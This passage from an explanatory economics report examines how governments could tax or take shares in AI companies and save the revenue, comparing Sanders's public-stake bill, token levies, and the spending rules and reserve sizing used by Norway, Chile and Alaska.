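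Sanders's office says that if share prices fell, "the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government". Losses on shares fall on shareholders, and the fund would be the largest one, although the government would lose no money of its own because it would have paid nothing for the shares. A 60 per cent fall in share prices, as in the example, would cut a payment of $1,030 to about $410. The cut would come quickly, because the formula uses the average value in the same year. The bill provides no reserve and no minimum payment. Its findings include the yearly dividend from Alaska's oil fund, which fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,312 in 2023.

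The Treasury would value shares that don't trade on a market at their latest transaction price or by appraisal, and would have to update that value only once a year. In a slump, the fund could therefore be authorised to spend 5 per cent of an outdated value that is too high. The bill also bars the fund from rescuing AI companies, which stops a failing firm from draining it but means that the fund would lose its whole stake if the firm collapsed.

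To stop companies escaping, the bill still treats some that move abroad as American. A company counts as American if its old shareholders still own more than half of it, or if managers run it mainly from the United States and it keeps a quarter of its staff, pay, assets or income there. A company with substantial business in its new home country is exempt. The rule would catch a firm that changed only its legal address, but it could do little about a new company founded in London or Singapore.

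The bill has little chance of passing. Republicans control Congress, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks called the plan "straight up confiscation of property", and Sanders doesn't expect it to become law, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders' AI bill would hand the public half of OpenAI* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Altman told Sanders he wanted the public to own shares but could not support 50 per cent. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed by the time the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* points out that the Senate can pass major tax bills with a simple majority, so a later version could be easier to pass than most laws.

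### Token taxes and Britain's dividend fund

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in a 2025 interview with Axios that perhaps 3 per cent of the revenue from each use of an AI model could go to the government for redistribution. Under such a levy, the example firm would pay 3 in the boom and 2.4 in the slump, whatever happened to its share price. According to Roll Call, he wrote more broadly in June 2026 of "taxes on relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax to finance a basic income, and of accounts that would give everyone some capital.

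The 3 per cent levy would raise little at current revenues. OpenAI and Anthropic together have annualised worldwide revenue of about $118 billion. A levy on all of it would raise $3.5 billion, or about $10 for each American. To match Sanders's $350 billion, the levy would need sales of almost $12 trillion.

Irwin and colleagues propose a percentage surcharge on the tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) that AI companies bill to customers. Only the AI company sees everything its model generates, so it could report too few tokens, and the cloud provider that runs the model would therefore check the count. Irwin and colleagues judge the surcharge easy to audit, unlikely to hold back innovation and less harmful to it than corporation tax, but they did not measure these effects. Their favourable rating depends partly on exempting businesses, since only final consumers'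 use would be taxed. An insurance company, for example, would owe nothing on letter-drafting software. Many of the jobs AI may replace are in businesses like this, and a welfare scheme that depended on the surcharge would miss most of their spending on AI.

It also matters whether the levy is a percentage of the price or a fixed charge per token. If the price of AI falls by 90 per cent and use doesn't grow, a percentage levy loses 90 per cent of its revenue. A fixed charge of 5 cents per million tokens would raise as much as before, but it would grow from 5 per cent of a one-dollar price to 50 per cent of a ten-cent price. More customers would then switch to models they run themselves, which Irwin and colleagues have not yet found a workable way to tax.

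Senators Mark Kelly, with his AI Horizon Fund, and Elizabeth Warren favour other charges on the industry. Warren has called for an AI tax that takes account of the electricity data centres use. A firm owes an electricity tax even when it makes a loss, but it can avoid the tax on its next data centre by building it elsewhere.

The British MP Liam Byrne wants to expand the existing Sovereign AI Fund into a National AI Dividend Fund. He published the idea on 30 August 2026 as his own suggestion, not government policy. *A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne, 2026) describes a permanent fund that would receive part of the gain whenever a private project profits from something scarce that the state provides, such as money, data or infrastructure. Such resources give a country without a leading AI company something to bargain with. Grid connections in Britain are so scarce that the network has offered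 Microsoft dates as late as 2033, and another 315 data-centre projects have applied for connections. A company might well give up some shares or revenue to be connected years earlier. Byrne's definition covers only gains, so the fund would still need a rule for years when the projects lose value.

### Would public shares raise the money?

Cameron makes the most direct case against relying on shares for revenue. Technology companies pay small dividends because they reinvest their profits, and a 5 per cent payout is about ten times their shares' normal yield. If the government forced them to pay more, they would grow more slowly, and growth is the reason for owning them. If it sold shares instead, it would gradually lose the votes that Sanders wants to use to control the companies. Cameron adds that the fund would never be worth $7 trillion, since investors would pay less for the companies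 if the state owned half of each and intended to slow them down.

The argument about dividends is a strong objection to Sanders's bill, which tries to keep every share and still spend 5 per cent. It is weaker against a fund that is allowed to sell shares. That fund could sell 5 per cent of its holding each year and keep its value steady if share prices rose by a little over 5 per cent a year. Its percentage of each company would halve in about 14 years, and its voting power would fall with it. The loss of votes would matter to a senator who wanted influence over the companies, but hardly to a pensioner.

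Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources the state already owned, unlike the fund Sanders proposes, as critics at the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, point out in Gioino (2026), *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI*. Norway also invests its oil and gas money in shares of thousands of foreign companies, so its fund can hold up when the oil price collapses. Sanders's fund would hold shares of the taxed companies themselves, so a slump in AI would reduce both the tax revenue from their profits and the value of the fund. Analysts quoted by The Center Square also expect the bill to drive AI companies abroad.

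Defenders of a public shareholding reply that the AI industry makes too little profit for a profits tax to be the right choice. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders describes the stock as far more valuable than the profits. In *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, the law professors Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026) argue that a tax is the best way to secure the public's position as a co-owner. On revenue alone, the case for shares is good. A share in a loss-making company is a claim on every later profit, and the company can't reduce that claim by writing off servers or paying licence fees to an affiliate in a low-tax country. Nobody has to predict how large those profits will be, either. But the shares may pay nothing for a decade, and households can't wait that long for a benefit.

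### Mixing the claims

Combining the three can protect the state when any one of them alone would fail. The table compares five situations for the example firm. The mix consists of a 10 per cent profits tax, a 2 per cent levy and a 5 per cent stake. In the price war, the firm charges 20 per cent less for the same work and makes no profit, and investors value it at 100 (an assumption). In the breakthrough, its sales rise by half without new fixed costs, its profit reaches 60 and its value reaches 1,200.

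| | 25 per cent profits tax | 5 per cent levy | 25 per cent stake | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boom | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Slump | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2.4 |
| Price war | 0 | 4 | 1.25 | 1.85 |
| Profit booked abroad | 0 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Breakthrough | 15 | 7.5 | 15 | 12 |

The levy alone raises more than the mix in all three bad situations, so a treasury that cared only about steady receipts would choose it. The main reason not to is that the levy raises little more than half as much as the mix in the breakthrough, when AI is most likely to replace many workers at once. A 5 per cent levy also takes the firm's entire profit in the slump, whereas the mix leaves the firm a little over half.

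The claims also reduce one another. If the firm can deduct the levy, its taxable profit is lower; investors pay less for shares in a company that owes more tax. If the firm's value falls in proportion to the profit left for shareholders, the mix raises about 4.6 instead of 5 in the boom, and 2.1 instead of 2.4 in the slump. The state also has to run three systems, with auditors to count tokens, inspectors to trace profits and valuers to price shares. Each system needs its own definition of an AI company, and companies will look for gaps between the definitions.

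The largest drawback is that the state can safely promise very little. The levy part of the mix brings in at least 1.6 in all five situations. A government that paid a permanent benefit from this part and saved the rest would spend only about a third of what it collects in the boom, while voters can see all the money coming in.

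## Deciding how much of the money may be spent each year

A finance minister who wants to save most of a boom's revenue will face pressure from many people with good reasons to spend it. Governments usually resist this pressure with a spending rule, a formula that sets how much of the revenue, or of a fund built from it, they may spend each year. But some rules that sound prudent put a state into debt as soon as a boom ends.

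### Four rules on the same eight years

The imaginary state from the earlier examples, whose AI revenue swings between 10 and 50 billion over eight years, could follow any of four rules:

- spend everything as it arrives
- from year 4, spend the average of the previous three years' revenue
- from year 3, spend a fixed 30 a year
- save everything and spend only the fund's return, at 3 per cent a year after inflation

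Until the second and third rules start, the state spends what it receives. The table shows each fund at the end of the year, in billions, and leaves out interest on the funds under those two rules.

| Year | Revenue, all spent | Three-year average | Its fund | Fixed 30 | Its fund | Return only | Its fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0.6 | 50 |
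| 3 | 45 | 45 | 0 | 30 | 15 | 1.5 | 95 |
| 4 | 50 | 31.7 | 18.3 | 30 | 35 | 2.85 | 145 |
| 5 | 15 | 41.7 | −8.3 | 30 | 20 | 4.35 | 160 |
| 6 | 10 | 36.7 | −35 | 30 | 0 | 4.8 | 170 |
| 7 | 25 | 25 | −35 | 30 | −5 | 5.1 | 195 |
| 8 | 45 | 16.7 | −6.7 | 30 | 10 | 5.85 | 240 |

Spending everything cuts the payout from 50 to 15 in a single year, so a household that had been getting 500 a month would get 150.

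The three-year average gives its highest payout, 41.7, in year 5, when revenue collapses, because it still includes the boom years. It gives its lowest, 16.7, in year 8, when revenue is back at 45. By year 6 the fund is 35 in debt because the state spends the early money twice. It spent the 20, 30 and 45 as they came in, and the payout of 31.7 in year 4 is a third of that same 95. If the state had saved from the start and paid out each year's revenue in three equal parts over the next three years, the fund could never have gone into debt, and it would have held 36.7 at the end of year 6. Recipients would have received 0, 6.7 and 16.7 in the first three years, and their payout would still have fallen by 60 per cent between years 5 and 8.

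A longer average gives steadier payments but takes longer to notice that the money has gone. If steady revenue falls by D for good, a state that spends the average of the last n years overspends by

D × (n + 1) / 2

before the payout catches up. With a three-year average that is twice the yearly loss, and with a ten-year average five and a half times.

With a fixed payment of 30, the fund gains 35 in years 3 and 4 but must cover a shortfall of 40 over the next three years, so it runs out in year 7. A payment of 29 would have been just low enough to prevent this. Even choosing 30 took luck, because it is the average over all eight years, which nobody could have known in year 3.

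Spending only the return is steady and never fails, but it pays only 4.35 in year 5 and 7.2 in year 9. To pay 30 a year this way, a fund would have to reach 1,000, which is 33 years of average revenue.

### Norway: the expected return

Norway follows the last of these rules. Since 2001 the state has put its whole net cash flow from oil and gas into the Government Pension Fund Global, and only parliament can take money out, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Norwegian Fiscal Policy Framework*. Withdrawals must follow the fund's expected return over time. Roughly,

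E = R + r × F,

where E is public spending, R the revenue the rest of the economy would bring in during a normal year, F the value of the fund at the start of the year, and r its expected return after inflation. The government set r at 4 per cent in 2001 and lowered it to 3 in 2017. The fund then held 7.5 trillion kroner, as the pensions magazine IPE reported, so the change took 75 billion kroner a year off the spending that the rule allowed.

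For 2027, Norway's government proposed to withdraw 608.4 billion kroner ($63.6 billion), or 2.7 per cent of its $2.3 trillion fund (Teknisk Ukeblad, *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år*, 2026; Asharq Al-Awsat, *Norway Plans to Spend $63.6 Billion from Wealth Fund in 2027*, 2026). A deal between the parties in November added 7.4 billion kroner, which hardly changes the percentage (Teknisk Ukeblad, *Budsjettavtalen*, 2026). In the Norwegian government's *Fiscal policy in 2026*, the withdrawal covers 26.8 per cent of budget spending. The imaginary state depends on AI for a similar share of its budget, 30 per cent, but a crash in the oil price would barely affect Norway's next budget.

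The rule allows higher spending in a crisis. Norway spent 3.6 per cent of the fund in 2021, during the pandemic, and budgeted 2.6 per cent for 2022, IPE reported. The Norwegian government says it has to stay below 3 per cent in good and normal years to afford such exceptions.

With a fund this large, the swings now come from the stock market. The fund was worth about 400 per cent of yearly mainland output (all output except oil and shipping) in 2023 and about 490 per cent in 2024, according to the IMF (2025). A government that spent exactly 3 per cent of the fund each year would have raised its spending by 2.7 per cent of mainland output in one year, and would have had to cut it by as much if the gain had reversed. Early estimates attributed more than 30 per cent of the 2024 rise to a weaker krone, which makes foreign shares worth more in kroner but not abroad. The finance ministry therefore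 spreads the effect of large changes in the fund's value over several years, which requires judgement. The IMF (2025) still finds that Norwegian spending tends to rise in good times, and says that revising the 3 per cent figure would only partly solve the problem.

Norway made its first deposit in 1996, so it took thirty years to build a fund that pays for a quarter of its budget.

### Chile: a panel that sets the price

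Chile's rule lets a state spend much of its resource revenue straight away. The government works out its structural revenue, which is what it would collect if the economy were at its trend and copper sold at its long-run price. It may then spend

E = T* + C* + d,

where T* is tax revenue at trend output, C* copper revenue at the long-run price, and d the deficit that the target allows, which is negative if the target is a surplus.

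Suppose a country mines 10 billion pounds of copper a year at a cost of $3 a pound. The state takes half the profit, but each year it may spend only what it would receive at the estimated long-run price. If that estimate is $4, it may spend $5 billion. When the market price is $5, the state receives $10 billion and must save half. When the price falls to $3.50, it receives $2.5 billion and takes another $2.5 billion from its savings. If the estimate were $4.50, the state could spend $7.5 billion. An estimate 12.5 per cent higher raises permitted spending by half because mining costs stay the same. A small fall in an AI firm's sales removes most of its profit for the same reason.

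A finance minister would be tempted to choose the higher price, so Chile leaves the estimate to an independent panel. Each expert forecasts the average price over the next ten years, and the government drops the highest and lowest forecasts and averages the rest. A second panel estimates trend output. The surplus target was 1 per cent of national output from 2001 to 2007, then half a per cent, then zero in 2009, when the government in practice suspended the rule to fight the recession. The next government aimed for a deficit of 1 per cent by 2014. Each new target listed in Hutchison (2015), *Economic Stabilization in Post Crisis World*, was looser than the last.

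The rule helped to separate Chile's spending from swings in copper revenue, according to *A New Fiscal Framework for Resource-Rich Countries* (Eyraud, Gbohoui and Medas, 2023). It is why the state had a fund to draw on in 2009. But the expert panels that estimate the long-run copper price and trend output have made persistent errors. They put copper too low in booms and too high in slumps, which led to larger deficits when the price collapsed. They have also overestimated trend output for years, which lets the government spend more than it should. Using independent experts removes the minister's bias, but they still can't predict the future, and their long-run price tends to follow the current one. The official long-run price rose from about $2.90 a pound for the 2021 budget to about $4.10 for the 2025 budget, after the market price had climbed.

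### Alaska: 5 per cent of an average

Alaska has saved part of its oil royalties in the Permanent Fund since the 1970s. For decades the state spent the fund's earnings mainly on a yearly dividend to residents. In 2018, two years after a governor had cut that dividend, the legislature passed a law that allows a yearly draw for both the dividend and public services. The rate was 5.25 per cent for three years and has been 5 per cent since. The formula is

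D = 0.05 × (V₁ + V₂ + V₃ + V₄ + V₅) / 5,

where the Vs are the fund's value at the end of the first five of the six preceding budget years. The formula skips the latest year, so legislators know the amount well before they write the budget.

Averaging a fund's value over several years softens a crash for the people who receive the money. If a fund worth 100 dropped to 40 and stayed there, the draw under Alaska's formula would be 5 in the first year and then 4.4, 3.8, 3.2, 2.6 and 2. Under Sanders's bill, which averages values within the same year, most of that cut would come at once. But under Alaska's formula the draws would total 19 in the first five years, and unless investment returns replaced that money, the fund would lose nearly half of the 40 it had left. A fund that held mainly AI shares could easily fall that far, while Alaska's, which holds many kinds of assets, probably wouldn't.

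The 5 per cent draw also relies on a much higher return than Norway assumes. If a state drew 5 per cent of its fund's current value each year and earned 3 per cent after inflation, the fund would lose a third of its purchasing power in twenty years. Basing the draw on an average of past values helps a little, because when the fund grows by 4 per cent a year, 5 per cent of that average is about 4.5 per cent of the current value.

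Alaska's formula limits annual withdrawals from the fund, but it doesn't divide the money between dividends to households and spending on schools and roads, so legislators argue about the split every year. Ossowski (2013), in *Fiscal Rules and Resource Funds in Nonrenewable Resource Exporting Countries*, notes that residents came to see the dividend as an entitlement, and that the state sometimes kept paying it, and adding to the fund, while borrowing elsewhere.

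### Do rules and funds steady spending?

Norway and Chile are the most commonly cited cases. Economists have also compared dozens of countries to see whether those with a fund or a rule have less procyclical budgets. A procyclical budget rises in booms and falls in slumps, which makes both worse.

*Managing the Oil Revenue Boom* (Villafuerte, Ossowski and colleagues, 2008), an IMF study, compared about 30 oil exporters during the price rise after 1999. Countries with funds or fiscal rules did not differ significantly from the others in how fast their spending grew or how closely it followed oil revenue. *Oil Boom Tests Producing Countries* (2007), by the same economists, reported that between 2000 and 2005 the governments used close to half of their extra oil revenue to spend more or cut other taxes. Several changed, bypassed or abolished the rules of their funds.

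By contrast, Sugawara (2014), in *From Volatility to Stability in Expenditure*, studied 68 resource-rich countries between 1988 and 2012 and found that public spending was 13 per cent less volatile in those with a stabilisation fund. Countries that set up such a fund may already be more careful with money, though, in which case a simple comparison would overstate the fund's effect.

Al-Sadiq and Gutiérrez (2023), in *Do Sovereign Wealth Funds Reduce Fiscal Policy Pro-cyclicality?*, tried to correct for this with data on 182 countries from 1980 to 2019. They estimated how likely each country was to set up a fund, given its income, growth, inflation, reserves, democracy and other factors. They then compared countries that had a fund with similar countries that did not, and found that spending was about 14 per cent less volatile in those with a fund. A second method, which models the decision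 to create a fund directly, implies a reduction of about 46 per cent. Both methods find a reduction, but their estimates differ so much on largely the same data that the exact figure is hard to trust. Neither method can fully adjust for a country's habit of caution, which the data don't measure.

Two other features of this study matter for planning a benefit. It measures government consumption, which covers public employees and purchases but not pensions or cash payments, and the effect it finds is fairly small. The imaginary state's total revenue typically lies 14 per cent above or below its average. If its spending swung by as much, cutting that swing by 14 per cent would bring it down to 12 per cent.

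A fund can have little effect because it doesn't limit what the government spends. A state that pays 10 into its fund and borrows 10 the same day has saved nothing, and Algeria often issued debt while filling its fund between 2000 and 2005. Ossowski therefore advises against funds with rigid deposit rules. He prefers Norway's kind, which receives the oil money and covers the budget deficit, so its balance shows how much the state is really saving.

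A limit on the deficit doesn't prevent overspending in a boom either. Eyraud and colleagues describe how Nigeria kept its deficit well below its ceiling of 3 per cent of output while oil was expensive, but raised spending, saved little, and broke the ceiling in 2015 and 2016. A state that relies on AI revenue could likewise balance its budget every year of a boom and still promise far more than it could fund afterwards. Rules like Norway's and Chile's, which don't tie spending to current resource revenue, held up better when oil prices crashed. Most of the resource-rich countries that kept to their rules in 2015 and 2016 had one of these types of rule, partly because such rules require smaller cuts in a slump.

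### How much is due to good government

Mongolia, whose payments to citizens outpaced its mining revenue, had more kinds of fiscal rule than almost any other country. By 2019 it had limits on debt, the deficit, spending and the use of revenue. It broke the debt and deficit limits after mineral prices fell, and parliament raised the debt limit several times as debt climbed to about 90 per cent of output. Norway's rule, by contrast, is a guideline that no court enforces. Ossowski points out that Norway was already running steady budgets before it adopted the guideline in 2001. Most parties already supported the policy.

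The wider evidence is similar. Bova, Medas and Poghosyan, in *Macroeconomic Stability in Resource Rich Countries*, studied 48 exporters of oil, gas and minerals from 1970 to 2014. They found that adopting a rule did not make spending significantly less procyclical, while the quality of political institutions did matter. A 2011 paper by Jeffrey Frankel, Carlos Végh and Guillermo Vuletin found that about a third of developing countries had stopped spending procyclically over the previous decade and begun to spend more in slumps than in booms. Better institutions, judged by ratings of corruption, law and order and the civil service, helped to cause the change. The usual explanation for the failures, given by Hutchison, is that when many interest groups compete for a windfall, each gains by getting its share spent before the others do.

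Not every study agrees. A 2013 paper by Asik, summarised in *Fiscal Policy in Oil‐exporting Countries*, found that funds did make spending steadier in 29 oil exporters, and found no link between budgets and the quality of institutions. Sugawara found that funds, rules and political institutions all helped. Good government probably explains more of the success of Norway and Chile than their formulas do, but a formula still has some use. A minister can cite it when refusing to spend more, and one who exceeds it breaks a public promise. A rule probably won't stop parties that compete to promise more money at every election, as Mongolia's did.

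Most rich countries with AI revenue have independent courts and auditors, but these may not be enough to guarantee saving. Ireland has both, as well as a budget watchdog, and still saves little of its corporation tax.

### Why AI revenue gives a rule nothing to stand on

A rule for paying out a steady amount requires an estimate of long-run income. Norway has to estimate the long-run return on shares and bonds, and Chile has to estimate the long-run price of copper. Investors have more than a century of records for both.

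Even with such records, experts struggle to tell a temporary change from a permanent one. Eyraud and colleagues note that commodity forecasts depend heavily on the price when they are made. In Colombia, the committee that advised on the budget rule treated part of the oil boom's revenue as permanent, and spending stayed above what the country could afford. Ossowski warns against using long averages of past prices because shocks to these prices can last for many years.

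The record for AI is much worse. The boom began with ChatGPT in late 2022, so a finance ministry has at best four full years of revenue, nearly all of them rising. Unlike copper, the product also keeps changing. The AI service that a customer bought in 2023 is obsolete, its price has collapsed, and different firms may be selling its successor. Tax law has changed too. South Korea, which plans to compare its chip tax with a ten-year trend, has a longer series, but most of it comes from before the boom.

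In the imaginary state, a trend estimated from a short record fails to reveal the boom. At the end of year 4, a ministry has recorded revenue of 20, 30, 45 and 50. The best-fitting straight line rises by 10.5 a year and reaches 52 in year 4. Revenue therefore appears to be slightly below trend at the peak of the boom, and a rule that saves everything above the trend would save nothing. The line predicts 62.5 for year 5, but only 15 arrives. By the end of year 8, a line fitted to all eight years is almost flat, at about 30.

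Waiting for better data would take too long. If each year's revenue varied independently around a fixed average, with the example's coefficient of variation of 0.47, a ministry would need

(1.96 × 0.47 / 0.1)² ≈ 85

years of figures to know the average to within 10 per cent, with the usual 95 per cent confidence. Slumps that last several years would make it longer, and the average for AI may not be fixed at all.

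Eyraud and colleagues suggest that oil states facing the same difficulty base their budgets less on estimates of underground wealth and more on the savings they actually have. A simple rule along these lines puts all the AI revenue into a fund and spends a fixed share of the fund each year. If the imaginary state spends 20 per cent of the fund's opening balance each year, and we again ignore interest, it pays 4, 9.2 and 16.4 in years 2 to 4, then 23.1, 21.5, 19.2 and 20.3 in years 5 to 8. Payments never fall by more than 11 per cent in a year, although revenue falls by 80 per cent. The state needs no forecast, and the fund can't run out, because the payment shrinks along with it.

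However, the state can't promise a fixed level of payment. If AI revenue stopped, the payment would fall by a fifth every year and halve in about three years. In year 4 the minister would also have to explain why people were getting 16.4 billion when the state had collected 50 billion, and spending a smaller share of the fund would make that harder. Spending 10 per cent a year instead of 20 would smooth the payments more, but the fund would have to reach 300 billion, rather than 150 billion, before it paid out as much as the state collects in an average year.

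## Sizing the reserve and choosing where to invest it

A government that wants to promise people a fixed payment needs a reserve that will cover the bad years. To work out the size, it can estimate how far revenue might fall and how long it might stay down, then decide how much spending to protect in the meantime.

### Adding up the shortfalls

Suppose the imaginary state wants to go on paying out 30 billion a year. In years 5 to 7 it receives 15, 10 and 25, so it falls short by 15, 20 and 5. It needs a reserve of 40, which is one and a third years of average AI revenue. In general the reserve is

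R = (P − A₁) + (P − A₂) + … + (P − Aₙ),

where P is the spending to protect each year and the As are the revenue in each of the n years of the slump.

The required reserve depends heavily on these assumptions. If the state protects only 20 of the 30, the shortfalls are 5 and 10, and a reserve of 15 is enough. If the worst shortfall lasts three years instead of one, the state needs 80.

The sum of 40 billion also leaves out two costs. Some of the state's other taxes come from AI staff and suppliers. If these average 20 billion a year and fall half as fast as AI revenue, the state loses another 13 billion over the three years. If the slump brings in new claimants who cost 5 billion a year, it needs 15 billion more. The total is then 68 billion, more than two years of average AI revenue, but the state had saved only 35 billion when the slump began.

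A ministry that planned for the worst case seen in the oil market would have to save far more. If AI revenue stayed 60 per cent below its average for eighteen years, as long as the oil price took to recover after 1985, the shortfalls would add up to 324, almost eleven years of average revenue. Governments are unlikely to save that much, so they have to accept some chance that the reserve will run out.

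### How likely is it to run out?

A ministry can use a Monte Carlo simulation to estimate the chance that its reserve will run out. A computer draws thousands of random revenue paths, applies the same spending plan to each and counts how many exhaust the reserve.

A simplified version of the example can be worked out by hand. Suppose AI revenue is either 44 or 16 each year, with equal chances, which gives about the same average and volatility. The state pays out 30, so its reserve gains or loses 14 a year. Five years give 32 possible sequences of good and bad years. A reserve of 40 runs out once there have been three more bad years than good ones, which happens in 7 of the 32. A reserve of 60 runs out only if all five years are bad.

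Real slumps tend to last, though. Suppose each year has a three-in-four chance of being like the year before. The average and the volatility don't change, but bad years now come in runs.

| Reserve | Chance of running out in five years, if years are independent | If slumps tend to last |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 22 per cent | 37 per cent |
| 60 | 3 per cent | 16 per cent |

The larger reserve is now five times as likely to fail. A ministry with four years of rising AI revenue has no data on how long slumps last, so it should run the simulation with several assumptions about their length and not rely on a single result.

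Bartsch (2006), in *How Much Is Enough*, used this method to size an oil fund for Nigeria, whose government took 84 per cent of its revenue from oil in 2005 (Bandiera, Budina and van Wijnbergen). He assumed that the government would base its spending on an average of past oil prices, and simulated how likely a fund of a given size was to run out over a number of years. With an average over three to five years, he judged a fund of about 75 per cent of 2004 oil revenue, or $16 billion to $18 billion, to be adequate. "Adequate" in a study like this means that the fund has an acceptably low chance of running out, though never zero.

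Nine months of revenue is less than the sixteen months in the example, mainly because Nigeria's spending would have followed the oil price down, while the imaginary state keeps paying 30. But a moving average adjusts late. By the formula given earlier for the cost of that delay, a fund of nine months' revenue could absorb a permanent fall of roughly 38 per cent with a three-year average, or 25 per cent with a five-year one, if revenue had been steady beforehand. The oil price fell by 55 per cent between 2014 and 2016. If revenue had fallen as far, a country whose spending had adjusted to the 2014 price would have needed a fund of more than a year's revenue.

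By 2017 Nigeria's three oil funds held far less than Bartsch's figure. Together they had under $3.9 billion, less than a fifth of that year's federal budget, according to NEITI, the country's transparency body for oil and mining.

A reserve can also be too big, since the people who go without the money now may be poorer than those who will receive it later. Landon and Smith (2015), in *Rule-Based Resource Revenue Stabilization Funds*, simulated several fund designs for an oil-producing region and compared how well off residents would be under each. Funds that built up very large assets or debts could leave residents worse off, while those with fixed deposit and withdrawal rates did well.

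### If the revenue never comes back

If AI revenue drops to 10 a year and stays there while the state keeps paying 30, its reserve of 40 will run out in two years. The state must then cut the payment by two-thirds at once.

The same 40 would pay for a much gentler change. The state could cut the payment by 4 each year, to 26, 22, 18, 14 and finally 10. The shortfalls would be 16, 12, 8, 4 and 0, which add up to 40. This would give households five years to adjust and the government five years to find other taxes.

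But if the minister waits a year to find out whether the fall is permanent, the wait costs 20, and the remaining 20 is only enough to spread the cuts over three years, at about 6.7 a year. A plan should therefore not depend on recognising a permanent fall when it begins. It is safer to start trimming the payment in the first or second bad year and restore it if the revenue recovers. A false alarm would delay a few billion of payments.

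### Where to keep the money

All these sums assume that the reserve is still worth 40 when the slump begins. If the state kept it in AI companies' shares and they lost 60 per cent, only 16 would be left. That covers the first bad year, when the shortfall is 15, and leaves 1 towards the 20 needed in the second. To have 40 after such a fall, the state would need 100 beforehand. In general, a reserve that could lose a fraction L of its value has to be

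R / (1 − L).

Norway has published an estimate of how large L might be. Its fund is heavily exposed to AI even though it invests widely. In June 2026, shares made up 72.1 per cent of the fund and technology companies made up 32.2 per cent of those shares, according to *The investments* (2026), the half-year report from Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs the fund. Technology shares were therefore about 23 per cent of the fund. The stake in Nvidia alone was worth $62 billion, according to BusinessToday's *Norway Wealth Fund Posts Record US$184 Billion Profit In First Half* (2026).

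The fund is more exposed to AI than its holdings in the technology sector suggest. Norges Bank's *Geopolitical risk and concentration risk in the equity index* (2026), a letter to the finance ministry, points out that investors also price companies outside that sector on the gains they expect from AI. Ten companies earned the fund about half of its return in the first half of 2026, according to figures in Norges Bank Investment Management's *First half 2026* (2026). Nine of them make chips or the machines that produce them. Nicolai Tangen, who runs the fund, says in Digi.no's *Tangen* (in Norwegian) that different things used to go wrong at different companies, but now a single cause could sink many of them.

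Each year Norges Bank Investment Management estimates how several disasters would affect Norway's fund. The "AI correction" in its *Stress testing* assumes that spending on AI fails to make the economy more productive, and that investors then expect lower profits and demand a higher return for holding shares. The managers estimated how far this would move share and bond prices and applied the result to the fund's holdings at the end of 2025. In this scenario, shares lose 53 per cent, while bonds gain 10 per cent because central banks cut interest rates. The fund as a whole loses 35 per cent, or 7.4 trillion kroner. A similar exercise a year earlier produced a loss of 18 per cent. If the fund fell 35 per cent from its June value, Norway's planned withdrawal for 2027 would be about 4 per cent of the fund, above the 3 per cent guideline.

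The managers choose these scenarios because they are extreme, not because they expect any particular one to happen. But the fund can also lose money quickly in ordinary times. Money.pl's *Wyparowało 160 mld dol. Norweski fundusz stracił 8 proc. wartości* (2026) (in Polish) reports that the fund lost more than $160 billion, about 8 per cent of its value, in a little over four months to early November, mainly because of American companies.

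A fund that held only AI companies' shares would do worse than Norway's, because it would have no bonds or other industries to cushion it. The 53 per cent fall is an average across all the shares in Norway's fund, about a third of which are in technology. To produce that average, technology shares would have to fall by 59 per cent if the others fell by 50 per cent, or by 79 per cent if the others fell by 40 per cent. A 60 per cent loss is therefore at the mild end for an AI-only fund such as the one Sanders proposes.

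| What the reserve holds | Loss in an AI slump, per cent | What is left of 40 | Size needed to have 40 left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term government bonds | about 0 (assumed) | 40 | 40 |
| Norway's mix | 35 | 26 | 62 |
| Norway's shares only | 53 | 19 | 85 |
| AI shares, milder case | 60 | 16 | 100 |
| AI shares, harsher case | 80 | 8 | 200 |

A reserve that the state may have to spend next year belongs in short-term bonds, because longer-term bonds lose much more value when interest rates rise. In the third quarter of 2026 the Norwegian fund's bonds lost 3.5 per cent while its shares gained 0.5 per cent, according to The Jakarta Post's *Norway sovereign wealth fund loses over $30 billion in 3rd quarter* (2026). Rising interest rates caused the bond losses, the fund's deputy head explained in NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026) (in Norwegian). The fund's managers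 also calculated that a repeat of 2022, when central banks raised rates sharply, would cut the value of its current bonds by 14 per cent and its current shares by 22 per cent. When interest rates rise by two percentage points, a typical seven-year bond loses about 12 per cent of its price, but a bond with six months to run loses about 1 per cent.

Norway's fund has earned 4.5 per cent a year after inflation and costs since 1998. If short-term bonds earn 1 per cent after inflation, a reserve of 40 billion held in them would earn 1.4 billion a year less than it would at Norway's rate, or nearly 5 per cent of average AI revenue. That is a reason to keep the reserve no larger than the sizing exercise requires and to put any further savings in a separate fund that can hold shares and wait out a crash.

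A state that depends on AI revenue would do better to limit that second fund's holdings in AI companies, even if the limit is crude and lowers returns somewhat. Without one, the state would lose taxes and savings in the same slump. Norges Bank advises against limits on single companies or sectors in Norway's own fund, arguing that a limit would have lowered past returns, that sector labels would miss much of the exposure, and that a company could escape a limit by splitting up. Those arguments are reasonable for an oil exporter, whose revenue doesn't come from AI companies.

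Tangen warns in Chief Investment Officer's *Norges Bank CEO Warns Disasters, Crises Could Wipe Out $2.4T SWF* that even in Norway, tax revenue and transfers from the sovereign wealth fund could both fall in a lost decade, while spending on unemployment benefits rises.

### Saving or paying off debt

Most governments that receive AI revenue already owe money, and they could use a windfall to repay some of it instead of building a reserve. In normal times, repayment is the better deal. If the imaginary state borrows at 4 per cent and its reserve earns 3, holding 40 billion costs it 0.4 billion a year, a loss called negative carry. The same calculation is central to a dispute in South Korea over borrowing to save.

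Paying down debt works as a safety net only if the state can borrow the money back in a slump, when lenders often want more interest. Over twenty years, the extra interest that investors demanded on Mexico's foreign debt tended to rise when the oil price fell, with a correlation of −0.59 (Ma and Valencia, 2024, *Welfare gains from market insurance*).

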